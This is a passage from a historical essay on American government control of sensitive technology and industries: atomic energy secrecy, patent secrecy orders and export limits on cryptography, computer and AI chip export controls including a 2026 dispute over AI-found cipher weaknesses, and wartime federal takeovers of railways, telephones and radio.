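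Oppenheimer and others thought Baruch had ruined the plan. His demands on the veto made it easier for the Soviet government to refuse. But the original report also gave it a reason to refuse, because the plan required foreign inspectors to move around a closed country whose government was secretly trying to build a bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Day 1946. Wellerstein thinks that Baruch, in making his changes, identified problems that negotiators of later arms treaties also faced, and that Stalin would probably not have accepted any effective plan.

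Under the 1946 act, a later treaty on atomic energy would override any provision that conflicted with it. Congress also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. The ban was meant to be temporary, but it stayed in force when the talks on international control failed.

### The break with Britain and Canada

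The ban made no exception for allies. British and Canadian scientists had worked on the wartime project. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in Quebec in 1943 to pool their countries' efforts, and in 1944 they privately agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. Almost nobody in Congress knew about these agreements. McMahon later told Churchill that he would not have passed the act in that form if he had seen the Quebec agreement.

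The 1946 act also barred the commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, becoming the third nuclear power. The act was meant to keep nuclear weapons in American hands, but it probably strengthened the case for a British bomb by removing the main alternative. Britain might have built one anyway, since ministers wanted it for status and defence. Canada, which had run a small reactor since September 1945, continued its reactor work and chose not to build a bomb.

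Congress allowed limited exchanges about reactors and the production of material in 1951, but only if the president certified in writing that a transfer would not endanger the United States. Congress restored close cooperation with Britain on weapons in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

### Espionage and the Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, though Groves had expected it to need up to twenty years. The device closely followed the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, because Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a detailed description in 1945. In December 1946, American codebreakers found the first clear sign of spying at Los Alamos in a 1944 Soviet cable that listed scientists there. They identified Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed the following January.

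The peacetime secrecy rules could not have prevented this leak, which happened before Congress wrote them. The leak also does not prove that secrecy was worthless. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, which took them about four years after they received the description. The stolen design saved them time, but most historians think they would have built a bomb within a few more years without it. On this evidence, the scarcity of material and the industrial work required delayed the Soviet bomb more than a lack of knowledge did.

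Officials released some secrets when it suited them. They had once listed implosion, the method of compressing plutonium with explosives, among the facts they would never release. In 1951 they declassified the basic idea so prosecutors could use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were on trial for spying.

### Private reactors and private fuel

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered at the United Nations to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. His advisers recognized that the American lead would not last, since others would soon develop the technology. To carry out his plan and to let companies build nuclear power stations, he needed Congress to change the law.

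Republicans wanted to allow private ownership of reactors. Many Democrats feared that the government was about to give away technology that taxpayers had paid for, and some senators held one of the longest filibusters in Senate history. Eisenhower signed the new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954. Companies could now own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel, which the law renamed "special nuclear material".

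The 1954 act kept the Restricted Data category, with almost the same definition, but made the information easier to release. Officials could now publish it if there was no "undue risk", rather than only if publication would not "adversely" affect national security. From 1955 companies could apply for permits to see secret data relevant to civilian work.

In 1964 Congress ended compulsory government ownership of special nuclear material, and from mid-1973 companies had to own the fuel in their power reactors.

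| | 1946 | 1954 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissionable material | Government owns all of it | Government owns it and supplies licensed users | Companies may own it under licence |
| Power reactors | Government only | Companies may own them under licence | No change |
| Nuclear weapons | Government only | No change | No change |
| Weapon designs | Restricted Data | Still Restricted Data, with easier release | No change |

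The government kept control of uranium enrichment much longer. It was the country's only commercial supplier for decades and did not sell its enrichment business to private investors until 1998.

Officials have never released the detailed designs of modern nuclear weapons, and much about enrichment technology is still secret. They have disclosed some specific facts about old weapons, including that the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium and had 32 detonators. But the law still treats nuclear information as secret until officials declassify it.

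### Did the monopoly delay nuclear power?

The monopoly delayed some companies that were interested in nuclear power. Before 1954 private companies could not own a reactor and could rarely see the information they needed to design one. In 1952 Congress's joint committee found broad interest in nuclear power and concluded that developing it would require arrangements that the 1946 act did not permit. By the end of 1954 companies had joined eighteen study teams the commission had set up to give them access to secret data.

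After 1954, companies were ready to build little at their own expense. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission invited them to own and run demonstration reactors. It offered to help with research and lend them fuel, charging only for what they burned. It received four proposals, none of which fully met its criteria, and two were really for government projects. The first full-scale plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began as a project to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier. The government owned the reactor, and nobody expected it to produce electricity at a competitive price.

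Manufacturers also demanded protection against the cost of a major accident. In 1957 Congress promised to cover $500 million of damage beyond what private insurers would pay, and capped total liability for each accident. By 1960 cheap coal and oil had made nuclear power look even less attractive. That year the commission hoped only that nuclear power would be competitive by 1968 where other fuels were expensive.

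A shortage of uranium also held back civilian reactors before 1952. The government's weapons programme was using the uranium, as defenders of private industry can fairly point out, but the government would have wanted it for bombs under any ownership rules and could have outbid every power company.

Foreign experience also counts against blaming state ownership for slow progress on nuclear power. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in 1954, and Britain opened a much larger plant in 1956. Both were state projects, and the British one also made plutonium for weapons. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the American government build six large reactors, but their bill failed in the House by twelve votes. If speed had been the main aim, a larger state programme would probably have achieved more than an earlier end to the monopoly.

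No American utility chose a large reactor mainly because of cost until December 1963, more than nine years after Congress allowed private ownership. Secrecy probably set back the industry's learning by a few years, but the price of competing fuels explains more of the delay. The industry's first successful designs came out of the government's work on submarine reactors.

### Whom the monopoly kept from power

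Congress worried about private power over atomic energy. The 1946 act required the commission to refuse any licence that might help a company build a monopoly, or to attach conditions that prevented it. But no company was trying to make its own bomb. Although the state monopoly stopped companies from owning dangerous material, the firms that ran the government's plants gained expertise that helped them dominate the later reactor industry.

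Foreign states were a much more immediate concern, as the spy scare and the rules against sharing with allies show. The act fell furthest short of its supporters' hopes in keeping the bomb from other countries. The Soviet Union had a bomb three years after Truman signed the act, and Britain had one six years after.

The fight over the two bills was mostly about the American military. At first, the civilian commission kept custody of almost the entire stockpile because Truman feared that officers might use nuclear weapons too soon. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that under Eisenhower and later presidents, the armed forces took custody of nearly every weapon but still needed presidential authority to use one. Congress did not have to change the law, because the 1946 act had always let the president order the commission to deliver as many weapons to the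 armed forces as he thought necessary.

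## Secrecy orders and export licences: cryptography and computers

American law treats nuclear information as secret from the moment it exists, but it has no such rule for other private discoveries. To restrict those, officials usually have to wait until the owner needs something from the government, such as a patent or an export licence. Between the 1970s and 2000, they used both patent applications and export licensing to restrict cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, but neither kept strong encryption from the public. Export controls on computers lasted longer, but officials had to keep rewriting them as ordinary computers became as powerful as the restricted ones.

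### How a secrecy order works

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the commissioner of patents shows the defence agencies and the nuclear authorities any application whose publication might endanger national security. If one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. This applies even to inventors who have never worked for the government or received its funding.

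Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, an inventor who wilfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can forfeit both the patent application and any claim to compensation. Inventors can't avoid the review by going abroad first, because they need a licence to file in another country within six months of filing at home. An order lasts a year, but the agency that asked for it can have it renewed without limit. The owner can appeal only to the secretary of commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office.

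An inventor can seek compensation once the patent application is otherwise ready for approval. The agency that wanted secrecy first estimates the loss its order has caused. If the agency and the inventor can't agree on a settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of its estimate, and the inventor can sue for more. The inventor then has to prove what the invention would have earned, even though the law kept it off the market. John Perry had a similar problem in 1935, when the government's own restrictions made it hard to show his loss on a gold bond.

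Secrecy orders vary in strictness. The Patent Office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (USPTO, 2025) describes three types. The mildest lets the inventor file in certain foreign countries and mainly prevents unlawful exports. Another applies the ordinary rules for classified documents, and a general order covers everything else.

The latest official count is for 30 September 2024, when 6,471 orders were in force. The figures come from the Patent Office, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects them:

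| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* says that 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in fiscal 2025 and that 18 new ones were imposed on private inventors. The rise in 2024 came mostly from the Navy and the Air Force, which sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, sponsored two. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the usual number of new orders at about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, which fits 2020 but not 2024.

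Owners rarely fight these orders. The Patent Office expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and twenty to relax one. Many owners are probably military contractors who expected secrecy anyway. Outsiders can't check whether the remaining orders are justified, because the government has not released its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 2018.

Yearly renewal was also a weak safeguard for a long time. The 1951 act let orders run without review during a national emergency, and President Truman had declared one in December 1950 over the Korean War. A 1980 report to the U.S. Congress found that this exemption from review had lasted until March 1979. The number of orders in that period peaked at 6,149 in 1958, which is fewer than in 2024.

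### Secrecy orders on cryptographers

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on ciphers, and did it in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others are tapping. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invented RSA, a practical encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Anyone with a computer could now use encryption that the NSA might be unable to break.

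Hellman had asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they wouldn't tell him. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that papers at its forthcoming symposium might break the Arms Export Control Act. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the symposium went ahead, and that professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would defend them. The government took no action. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone.

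The government then issued official secrecy orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a letter threatening him with prison if he disclosed how it worked to anyone except federal agents. The letter gave no reason, end date or information about an appeal.

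Carl Nicolai and three partners received their secrecy order the same month. Their Phasorphone scrambled voices on citizens' band and marine radio, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, and they planned to adapt it for telephones. It cost about $100, far less than competing devices. Time reported that NSA officials had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that the inventors had refused both.

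The NSA was divided over the Phasorphone. Schneier (2021), in *Newly unclassified NSA document on cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes an internal history in which neither the research directorate nor the one responsible for protecting American communications wanted secrecy. A senior official said it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The Operations directorate disagreed, and the Patent Office issued the secrecy order.

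Both cases caused an outcry in the press. The Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October, and no court ever ruled on either. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers had advised the White House that using arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The rules nevertheless remained in place for almost two more decades.

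### Voluntary review

The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In the summer of 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, that projects by two of RSA's inventors could seriously harm national security if the results were published. He suggested that the NSA might fund the projects instead. The foundation funded both, but Leonard Adleman had to let it review potentially secret results for up to 60 days before publication. Ronald Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that condition and negotiated different wording.

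A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. An author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a panel of five or publish anyway. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that the voluntary system would become compulsory.

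By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to only two, and settled both cases with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Wallerstein thought the review system would be hard to copy in other fields, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject.

The scheme was useful as a courtesy between people who knew each other, but it couldn't stop someone who wanted to release a paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

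### Encryption as a munition

The State Department licensed exports of encryption under the same rules as weapons. From 1992 it readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, although Americans could buy much stronger versions at home.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possible values. A computer that tests a million keys a second needs about 13 days to try them all. With a 56-bit key, then the American standard for business, the same computer needs 65,536 times as long, or roughly 2,300 years. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

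The rules were hard to apply to software, which people could copy for free. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but refused to let him export the same code on a disk, even though readers abroad could type it in from the book.

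In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which was aimed at communications inside the United States. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to tap a line could obtain both halves. Use was voluntary, but the government planned to buy phones containing the chip and to make them easy to export.

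The chip sent a block of data with each call to identify the key the police would need. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that the checksum on this block had only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which typically took about 65,000 attempts, and then make calls that the police couldn't decrypt. The flaw was embarrassing, but the bigger problem was that few private customers wanted a phone whose key the government held, and foreign buyers had even less reason to want one. Officials spent the next few years promoting other schemes for storing keys, with little success.

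### The Bernstein case and the retreat

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. An appeals court agreed by two to one in May 1999. It withdrew that decision in September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the panel could decide.

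By then the government had been loosening its export controls for several years. In late 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and moved it to the Commerce Department, which let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop ways for officials to recover keys. In 1998 the department dropped that condition and allowed exports of stronger products to banks and some other customers. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code publicly if they notified the government.

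The courts probably had less influence on this than their prominence in the story suggests. Karn had lost his case in 1996, and an Ohio judge ruled against another professor in 1998, so the government could reasonably hope to win eventually. Bernstein wanted only to publish source code, and no court had ordered officials to let Microsoft or Netscape sell finished products abroad, which was the change the industry cared about most.

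Commercial pressure fits the timing better. By 1999, more than 250 members of the House of Representatives had backed a bill to free encryption exports. That June, a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. A foreign bank could therefore buy strong encryption from a non-American supplier, and American companies could name for Congress the competitors they were losing sales to.

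Free copying made complete control of encryption impossible from 1991, but the government kept its export rules for nine more years. The weak export versions still helped the NSA because most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser or phone, even though a determined user could download PGP. These versions also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using leftover 1990s export ciphers. Copying had removed much of the rules' security benefit, and with foreign competitors in the market, the rules cost American companies too much to justify the rest.

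### The request to pause cryptography research in 2026

In 2026 the NSA became worried about AI systems that could find weaknesses in ciphers, but in July Anthropic was still publishing weaknesses found by its model Claude. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

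*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused.

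The *New York Times* reported the request on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted both companies to stop and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. On 2 December, the government had issued two warnings that were hard to reconcile. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

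On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They described no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause. The weaknesses do not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

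Two days later the NSA was reportedly considering further limits (Abdullahi, 2026, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research*; Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). By 8 December the agency was disputing the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

The Invention Secrecy Act would not help the NSA much here, because it applies only when somebody seeks a patent. The request looks more like the voluntary review of 1981, with fewer parties and a much stronger reason to worry about a blockbuster. It may also be less voluntary, because a company that needs the agency's goodwill for its next release can't refuse as easily as a professor with a paper could. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled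 back several.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that people trust ciphers because researchers have spent decades trying to break them, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the joint statement gives her some support, since if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third laboratory may well do the same.

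A short pause would still have some value. Moving the internet to new cryptography takes years, so delaying the spread of an attack by even six months would give many systems time to switch before they were exposed. But if researchers stop looking for attacks, defenders also learn later which systems to replace first. Limiting who can see the methods seems easier to justify than stopping the research, and the companies say they have already limited access.

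*The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) compares the dispute with the one in the 1990s. The comparison fits the question of who may do research, but the government's position on encryption has changed. Officials, who in the 1990s wanted foreigners to use weaker ciphers, were urging a faster move to stronger ones in December 2026.

### CoCom and the computer limits

Export control has worked better on machines than on ideas, because a computer has to be built and shipped. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. They kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses, and each government enforced them under its own law. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but any member could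 block another's request to sell a listed item.

Its members did not always catch cheating. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools, fitted with Norwegian controllers, that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public only in 1987. Soviet planners also obtained Western computers through front companies and based a large family of machines on IBM's designs. The controls therefore did not keep the Soviet Union out of computing, but they did make it harder to buy machines and spare parts in quantity.

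CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales.

Computers were especially hard to regulate with control lists because they improved so quickly. American officials rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export licence above a set limit. A limit that covered only a few supercomputers one year could cover office machines a few years later.

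| Change | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same countries, civilian and military buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same |
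| January 2002 | 190,000 | Same |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, from 7,000 to 190,000, doubling about every 15 months. The dates from 1999 on are those of the announcements, and sellers had to wait longer for the changes to take effect. A 1997 law required the president to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the limit for these countries, and computers kept getting faster during that time. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a machine that export law treated as a weapon.

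Even with a higher threshold, buyers could still link many small computers that needed no licence into a cluster as powerful as a computer that did. Congress's auditors concluded in 2002 that MTOPS was no longer a useful measure, and the government replaced it with another formula in 2006.

Some earlier limits may have been useful even though officials changed them often. A military program that needed a fast computer in 1996 but could not get one until 2000 would have been delayed. But under this system officials could only try to keep rivals a few years behind, and they had to keep each limit above the speed of the computers that shops were selling.

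### AI chips

In September 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected that approach for the most advanced chips. He said the United States should no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead of its rivals and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In October the Commerce Department began to require licences to export powerful AI chips to China. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which include nearly all the best ones. It does not require owners in the United States to register their chips, a measure some writers now propose.

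The main measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The 2022 rule applied only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon sold China the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

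A year later the department dropped the data-exchange test and added limits for slower chips. The new rule also covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which scores about 5,280. Because the limits were published, Nvidia could design products to stay below them. It replaced the RTX 4090 in China with a slightly slower card and designed the H20 for Chinese data centres. The H20 scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below one of the new limits, 2,400.

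Policy has since become less consistent. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, then agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200, with 25 percent going to the government. These deals combine the aim of keeping power from a foreign rival with that of raising money, and the government earns more when it approves more exports.

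Smugglers have also supplied China with AI chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached the country illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million of Nvidia chips within eight months.

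Instead of smuggling chips, Chinese companies could rent them, training models over the internet on Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Enforcing the rule will be harder than checking a shipment, because data centre owners have to know who their customers really are. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to chips rented abroad.

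China seems to be much further behind in chips than in AI models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. But in December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best closed models on public sale.

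The chip controls have therefore limited China's computing capacity much more than they have held back its best public models. This is partly because Chinese developers have used foreign chips, whether bought legally, smuggled or rented. They have also learned to do more with less computing power, using methods that spread as easily as encryption software did in 1991.

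## Taking over working companies: railways, radio and steel

The American government has several times run private companies itself in wartime, usually intending to give them back. This goes further than an export licence, which limits what a company may sell but leaves its owners in charge. The government ran the railways, the telephones and most of the country's commercial radio stations during the First World War, and it tried to run the steel mills during the Korean War. In most of these cases officials wanted trains, calls or steel and did not object to the owners' power. But in the case of radio, the Navy also wanted to get a British company out of American communications.

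### Why the government took the railways

In April 1917, when the United States entered the war, nearly 700 railway executives promised to run their lines as a single system. They moved troops efficiently, but each company still looked after its own customers, and laws against cartels made pooling traffic risky. By November the country was short of 148,000 freight cars, according to Financial History (2024). The companies' joint board waited until 24 November to order the crowded eastern lines to share all their tracks and equipment. By then officials in Washington and many railway managers had lost patience, and Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War* reports that the managers appealed to the government to run the lines as one system.

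President Wilson took possession of the railways by proclamation on 26 December 1917. A 1916 law on army funding gave the president clear authority to take over any transport system in wartime. The treasury secretary, William McAdoo, became director general of the railroads. He gave the supervisory jobs to experienced railway managers and told them to stop favouring their own companies.

McAdoo's managers could now ignore which company owned what. They ran two companies' single tracks as one double-track line. They refused to let a shipment start until someone had promised to unload it promptly at the other end. They replaced 564 ticket offices with 101 shared ones. A year later the shortage of freight cars had become a small surplus. The government could do all this without buying the companies, because it needed only the power to make competitors share, which the companies could not legally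 or practically exercise over one another.

### Rent, losses and the return

The Federal Control Act of March 1918 set the owners' compensation (U.S. Congress, 1918). Each railway would receive an annual rent of up to its average operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. A railway that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years could get $10 million a year. At that rent, the government kept the extra $3 million if the railway earned $13 million in a year under government control, and made up the missing $4 million if it earned $6 million.

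The government also had to return each railway in substantially as good repair as when it took over. Companies that rejected the offered rent could take up to 90 percent of the estimate and dispute the rest, first before three referees and then in the Court of Claims. Railway companies could not raise dividends without the president's approval.

The government lost money under this arrangement. It raised wages from 1 January 1918 but did not raise fares and freight rates until about July, and that delay explains the whole deficit of roughly $200 million for the year. Strikes and a fall in traffic made the losses worse in 1919. By 1921 officials put the operating loss for the whole period at more than $1.2 billion.

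The deficit had more to do with the decision to raise railway workers' pay without charging customers enough to cover it than with how well officials ran the trains. Critics blamed overstaffing, but although the number of employees rose from 1.65 million in 1916 to 1.89 million in 1919, total hours worked fell slightly because the government had introduced an eight-hour day. Freight traffic was about the same in both years, and passenger traffic was a third higher in 1919.

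After the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress to extend government control for five years. He thought the railways needed huge investments that private owners were unlikely to make, as Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* explains. The railway unions, which had gained members and national agreements on working conditions, wanted permanent public ownership. Shippers and travellers, though, had put up with the restrictions for the sake of the war and now wanted their old choices back. Early in 1919 a Senate filibuster blocked $750 million that the railway administration needed to pay its bills. The administration had to postpone payments and call in loans until Congress voted the money that summer. In May 1919, Wilson announced that the railways would go back to their owners.

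Congress set the terms of the return in the *Transportation Act of 1920*, and the companies regained their lines at 12:01 a.m. on 1 March 1920. For the next six months the government guaranteed them half their annual rent, and no railway could cut its rates without permission. Railways that owed the government for wartime improvements could repay over ten years at 6 percent interest. The guarantee cost taxpayers about $670 million more, because the companies that accepted it ran at a loss even under their own managers.

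The parties then argued about repairs. Nobody had surveyed the tracks at the start, so nobody could prove how much they had deteriorated. The companies wanted to compare physical condition, while the government wanted to compare spending, adjusted for higher prices and wages. By July 1921 the government had settled $226 million of these claims for $68 million. The railway administration formally existed until 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

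### Higher telephone charges

Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph companies at the end of July 1918, under a resolution Congress had passed two weeks earlier. He put them under the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the Post Office to run both services permanently. The companies' executives continued to manage them.

Burleson soon introduced a charge for connecting a new telephone, and in January 1919 he raised long-distance rates by about 20 percent. Several states objected that setting local rates was their job, but the Supreme Court ruled that wartime federal control overrode state authority. Congress returned the companies to their owners at the end of July 1919 but kept Burleson's rates in force for up to four more months while the companies applied to state regulators. Customers noticed the new charges more than any improvement in service, which did much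 to discredit Burleson's plan for a permanent postal system.

### The Navy's bid for a radio monopoly

By 1912 the only important American company carrying commercial radio messages was American Marconi, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. British firms already dominated the undersea telegraph cables. Navy officers worried that Britain would control both cable and radio communication across the oceans. They also complained that private stations interfered with naval signals.

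The Navy tried to get its radio monopoly before the war. In December 1916 the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. American Marconi's general manager, Edward Nally, was already fighting a draft of the bill. The draft would have let government stations compete for private business while a cabinet secretary set the private companies' prices, and it did not specify who would determine a "reasonable" purchase price. Congress was still holding hearings when relations with Germany broke down.

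On 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the war, Wilson used a 1912 radio law to take control of radio stations. The State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) let the Navy take over any station it needed and close the rest, and the Navy took over 59. A week earlier, in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, Daniels (1917) had urged the government to go further by buying stations and running them "in peace and war". He saw the emergency as a chance to get what Congress had not yet granted.

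Daniels then used wartime money to buy the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and patents, along with American Marconi's coastal stations, but not Marconi's four high-power stations for sending messages overseas. These purchases increased the number of naval stations from 58 to 111, according to the New York Herald (1918). When Daniels asked Congress in December 1918 to make the Navy's control permanent, Representative George Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of spending public money on a system that Congress had declined to buy. The committee unanimously shelved the bill on 16 January 1919. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, blames the defeat partly on the November elections, in which the Republicans had won both houses.

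### How the Navy stopped a sale

Once public ownership was no longer an option, most of the Navy's radio officers decided that a strong private company under American control would be good enough. Their opportunity came from the Alexanderson alternator, a large rotating machine made by General Electric (GE) that produced continuous radio waves powerful enough to cross an ocean reliably. British Marconi wanted exclusive use of it and offered just over $3 million for 24 complete transmitters. GE had spent more than $1 million developing the machine and had no other large customer.

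Commander Stanford Hooper, who ran the Navy's radio division, asked GE to wait. On 8 April 1919 he and Rear Admiral William Bullard, the new director of naval communications, met the company's executives in New York. Bullard appealed to their patriotism and did not rely on any legal power to stop the sale. He argued that selling the alternator would give Britain a near-monopoly of world communications. Owen Young, a GE vice-president, replied that the company needed a buyer. After lunch Hooper suggested creating an American company to buy the alternators, and promised that the Navy would do what it properly could to get the new company a monopoly of long-range radio.

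Bullard had also taken Young aside and told him, as a "state secret", that President Wilson personally wanted the sale stopped. Young acted on this claim, though he had no easy way to check it. Aitken (1985), in *The Continuous Wave*, doubts that the president had said anything so specific. Wilson's doctor had given Bullard a vague message in Paris that something about radio needed attention, and only days before the meeting Bullard had told Hooper that he had no idea what it meant. Howeth is more inclined to believe that Bullard had secret instructions.

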